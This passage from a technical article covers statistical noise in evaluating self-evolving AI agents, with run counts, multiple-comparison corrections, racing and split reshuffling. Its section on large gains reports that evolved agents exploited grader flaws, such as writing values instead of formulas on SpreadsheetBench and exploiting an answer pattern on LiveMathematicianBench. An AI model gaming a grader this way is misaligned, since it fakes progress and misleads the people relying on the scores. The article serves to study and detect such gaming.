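The design separates two sources of variation. Scoring the same agent repeatedly gave an SD of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The true quality of agents from different runs of the same method had an SD of 0 to 12.3 points. This second source is analogous to training-run variation, though no training takes place. With both sources combined, the score from one run, evaluated once, had a typical SD of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

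Published differences between methods are about this size. In nine papers with 171 comparable results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run. The table shows how many runs of each method it would take to confirm a given lead with 80% power, and how often running each of four methods once identified the best one.

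| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point lead | Runs for a 3.4-point lead | Runs for 3.4 points, if each agent is scored many times | Single runs identify the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 3 | 33% |

Guessing would identify the best method 25% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, most of the noise comes from scoring, so scoring each agent many times reduces the required runs from 23 to 3. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the runs themselves differ more, so repeated scoring helps less.

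The 33% on Terminal-Bench partly reflects how similar the methods are. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of the four methods averaged between 71.9% and 73.5% over all runs. These averages are uncertain by roughly half a point or more, so it's unclear which method is best, and choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

The run counts are also inadequate for claims about new tasks. The researchers always used the same test tasks, so their scoring noise includes only answer noise, not instance noise. Terminal-Bench's test split has only 53 tasks. At a success rate of 70%, the formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives an SD of 6.3 points for one score, well above the 4 or so they typically measured. Although 23 runs can show that one method beats another on these 53 tasks, adding more runs on the same tasks can't show that it would also win on 53 others.

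### Choosing candidates by noisy scores

The same noise affects each step within a run. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 candidate skills and tested each repeatedly on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then simulated choosing the better of two skills based on one attempt with each. The choice was right 49.7% of the time. Rules from two of the evolution methods, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

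These results would be unsurprising if the skills were all equally good. To check this, the researchers tested a separate pool of 100 skills 16 times on each of ten tasks. The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of its 160 attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. This 8.3-point lead is weak evidence that the skills differ, because it is based on the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the ten tasks were equally hard, each score would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good skills would lead the average by about 10 points by chance. Differences in difficulty between tasks would lower this expected lead somewhat.

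In a better test, the researchers estimated the success rate from picking the best skill for each task, then ran the same estimate on simulated pools of identical skills. The estimate was 61.8% for the real pool and 58.4% for the simulated ones. The 3.4-point difference suggests that some skills really are better on some tasks, but it shrank to 2.2 points, within the range of chance, under a different setting of the statistical model.

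The errors add up over a run. Two of the methods chose candidates by a single attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, so one extra success raised the score by 5.6 points. Agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on their own validation scores, but when the researchers rescored every version eight times per task, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

Averaging 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one raised one method's average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%. With one attempt, a mediocre candidate would sometimes score 80% by luck, and the search stalled because later candidates could not beat it. But averaging requires 16 times as many validation attempts per candidate, which leaves less room for search under a fixed budget. Hu and Tang found that GEPA's real gains did not grow when they gave it more validation questions.

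### Large gains that come from the grader

Some published gains in agent evolution are 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on 12 benchmarks and found that most came from quirks in the grading.

In SpreadsheetBench, for example, agents edit workbooks. The released grader did not recalculate formulas, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. Agents learned to write computed values instead of formulas, and their scores rose by about 30 points. In some of LiveMathematicianBench's multiple-choice questions, one option is that a stronger result than the others can be proved. That option was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared, so an agent could get those right without doing any mathematics.

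The researchers added a single sentence to the original agent, such as an instruction to write values instead of formulas. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with gains above 3 points, that sentence alone reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the graders and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

These gains would easily pass any of the significance tests in the earlier sections. Those tests show whether a score difference would probably appear again on other instances or in another run, and these gains would, because the grader makes the same mistake every time. To find such errors, a developer has to read a sample of graded answers, check which change produced the gain, and rescore with a corrected grader.

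A large gain can also be real. On ALFWorld, two methods improved agents by 16 to 32 points because the original agent kept only the last two steps of its work in memory. Changing that setting alone gained 29 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several articles, 5 to 8 points of the gain remained after the repair because the agents had become better at finding the articles.

The SpreadsheetBench results also show that a search is more likely to find a large gain than a small one. Writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points under the faulty grader, and all eight runs of one method discovered this. Under the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points because the recalculation software could not evaluate some formulas. Those 6 points amount to only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and 2 of 12 newly evolved agents kept the habit.

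### Correcting for several comparisons

Testing many configurations also produces false claims. Four models make six pairs. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, if the tests were independent. They are dependent because the pairs share models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and got at least one false claim 19% of the time.

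The usual search has the same problem, even if the developer runs only one test. Suppose 20 new configurations are all as good as the current one, and the developer tests only the best-scoring one against it. By the normal approximation, that configuration will appear significantly better about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single configuration chosen in advance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For six pairs, a p-value must be below 0.0083, which reduced the false claims in Mandujano Reyes's simulation to 4%. Holm's version gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences:

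1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, here six.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 5% divided by five, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

By the sample-size formula, using Bonferroni's threshold for six comparisons requires about 1.54 times as many instances as a single comparison for the same power. Comparing all 190 pairs among 20 configurations requires about 2.6 times as many, and comparing 20 new configurations only with the current one requires 1.9 times as many. Testing only the winner on fresh instances avoids the correction because it involves a single comparison.

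Mandujano Reyes also tested six similar language models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with one.

### The one-standard-error rule

If several configurations score about the same, a developer may prefer the simplest or cheapest. The one-standard-error rule is a common way to do this:

1. Find the highest validation score and its score SD.
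2. List all configurations that score within one SD of it.
3. Choose the simplest of them, for example the smallest model or the shortest prompt.

If the top score is 82.4% on 1,000 questions, its SD is 1.2 points, so the developer chooses the simplest configuration that scores at least 81.2%. The one-SD margin is a convention, not a significance threshold. The rule takes no extra computing, but it gives up some accuracy whenever the more complicated configurations really are better.

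For configurations scored on the same questions, the SD of the gap between their scores is a better measure than the score SD. With 5% disagreement, the SD of the gap is 0.71 points, so a configuration 1.2 points behind the winner is 1.7 SDs behind and probably worse. Using the score SD here would give up more accuracy than the developer may realize. The rule also does not remove selection bias, because the chosen configuration is on the list for having scored well. It still needs rescoring before anyone reports its accuracy.

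### Racing and other adaptive schemes

Scoring all 20 configurations on 1,000 questions takes 20,000 answers, many of which go to configurations that are clearly worse. Racing methods first score every candidate on a few instances, drop those that fall behind, and use the rest of the evaluation budget on the remaining candidates. A simple version might work as follows.

1. Score all 20 configurations on the same 250 questions (5,000 answers).
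2. Score the best ten on 500 more (5,000 answers).
3. Score the best four on another 2,000 (8,000 answers).

This takes 18,000 answers and tests each finalist on 2,750 questions, so the SD of a finalist's score is about 0.76 points instead of 1.26. It also requires writing nearly three times as many questions. The main risk is dropping the best configuration early. After 250 questions in the first round, the score SD is 2.5 points, so that round should eliminate only candidates that are far behind.

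FocusedILS, by Hutter and colleagues, sets the number of instances for each configuration during the search. To compare two configurations, it runs the one with fewer instances on more of them, until one configuration has been run on at least as many instances as the other and does at least as well on the instances they share. It then gives the winner extra runs. The search therefore discards bad configurations quickly and runs good ones on many instances. Comparing only on shared instances prevents a configuration from winning because it was run on easier ones.

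Checking the results after every instance invalidates an ordinary significance test. *PACE* (2026), a method for agents that modify themselves, uses a test that remains valid. The test works like a series of bets on the new version, one for each instance where the old and new versions disagree. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the new version is right, and shrinks by half when it is wrong. The search accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

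An obvious improvement needs few instances, and eight straight wins are enough. But the 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates may accept up to five of them on average.

### Redrawing the split for each configuration

Developers tuning settings on one small dataset usually split it once into training and validation parts and use that split for every configuration, which keeps the comparisons paired. But a long search can end up with settings that suit that particular split. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this "overtuning" when the chosen settings then do worse on new data.

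In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that drawing a new random split for each configuration often gives a better final model. They ran searches over 500 configurations on tables of 500 to 5,000 examples and tested the selected models on 5,000 separate examples. With a single 80/20 split, redrawing improved the results substantially, often to the level of five-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many model fits. Redrawing made little difference to cross-validation, because it already uses every example for validation.

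The case for pairing still holds when there are only two configurations, but in a large search, similar configurations share more of their luck than dissimilar ones do. A fixed split may favour a whole group of similar but mediocre configurations, which then all score higher than the good ones. With a new split for each configuration, luck varies within each group, so some of the good configurations are likely to score well.

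Redrawing helps most when many settings are nearly as good as the best one and the scores are noisy. It can hurt when the best settings are clearly better than the rest, or when noise shifts the scores of nearly all configurations in the same way. On small datasets, it also usually made results worse for log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Redrawing needs no extra computing, but it makes the candidates' errors less correlated, so the winner's score overstates its true performance by more. This makes it even more important to rescore the winner on untouched data.

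### Picking the top score anyway

A developer can choose the top-scoring configuration even if it is not significantly better than the others. If 20 configurations are equally good, the winner's score is 2.4 points too high, but choosing that configuration does not reduce performance.

The average loss from picking the higher score is also limited when the configurations differ. If the true gap between two configurations is d, this choice loses d points when the scores come out in the wrong order. Large gaps rarely come out in the wrong order and small ones lose few points, so the average loss is never more than 0.17 times the SD of the measured gap. For A and B on the same 1,000 questions, that limit is 0.12 points.

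Switching from A to B only when the difference is significant can lose much more than picking the higher score. If B is truly one point better, the paired test on 1,000 questions detects this only 29% of the time, so a developer who keeps A unless the test is significant loses 0.71 points on average. Picking the higher score loses 0.08. If B is instead one point worse, using the test is better, but only by 0.08 points.

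Hu and Tang similarly found that requiring a significant McNemar test before accepting a rewrite lowered real accuracy by 7 and 12 points in two sets of runs, compared with accepting the best-scoring rewrite. Two other, more careful rules, one that confirmed the winner on separate questions and one that used results from a pilot, also did no better than taking the top score over whole runs.

This argument assumes that the developer has no reason to favour the current configuration. If switching is expensive, B's expected advantage has to be large enough to justify it. If most changes are harmful, as most of the models' later rewrites were in Hu and Tang's experiments, a small lead is probably luck. For this case, Hu and Tang give a threshold. When proposed changes have an average effect of μ and true effects that vary with an SD of s, and the gap has an SD of e, the developer should switch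 only if the measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/s². If changes make accuracy 2 points worse on average, with an SD of 2 points, the threshold is 0.25 points when the SD of the gap is 0.71, and about 1.6 points when it is 1.77. The formula requires good estimates of μ and s, and the rule that estimated them from a pilot did worst on the task with the smallest pilot.

A published claim that B is better also affects other developers, who may adopt B's settings, build on them or stop looking for alternatives, and who can't see how many candidates B was chosen from. A developer can therefore reasonably deploy the top-scoring prompt today but wait to report it as an improvement until it wins on fresh instances.
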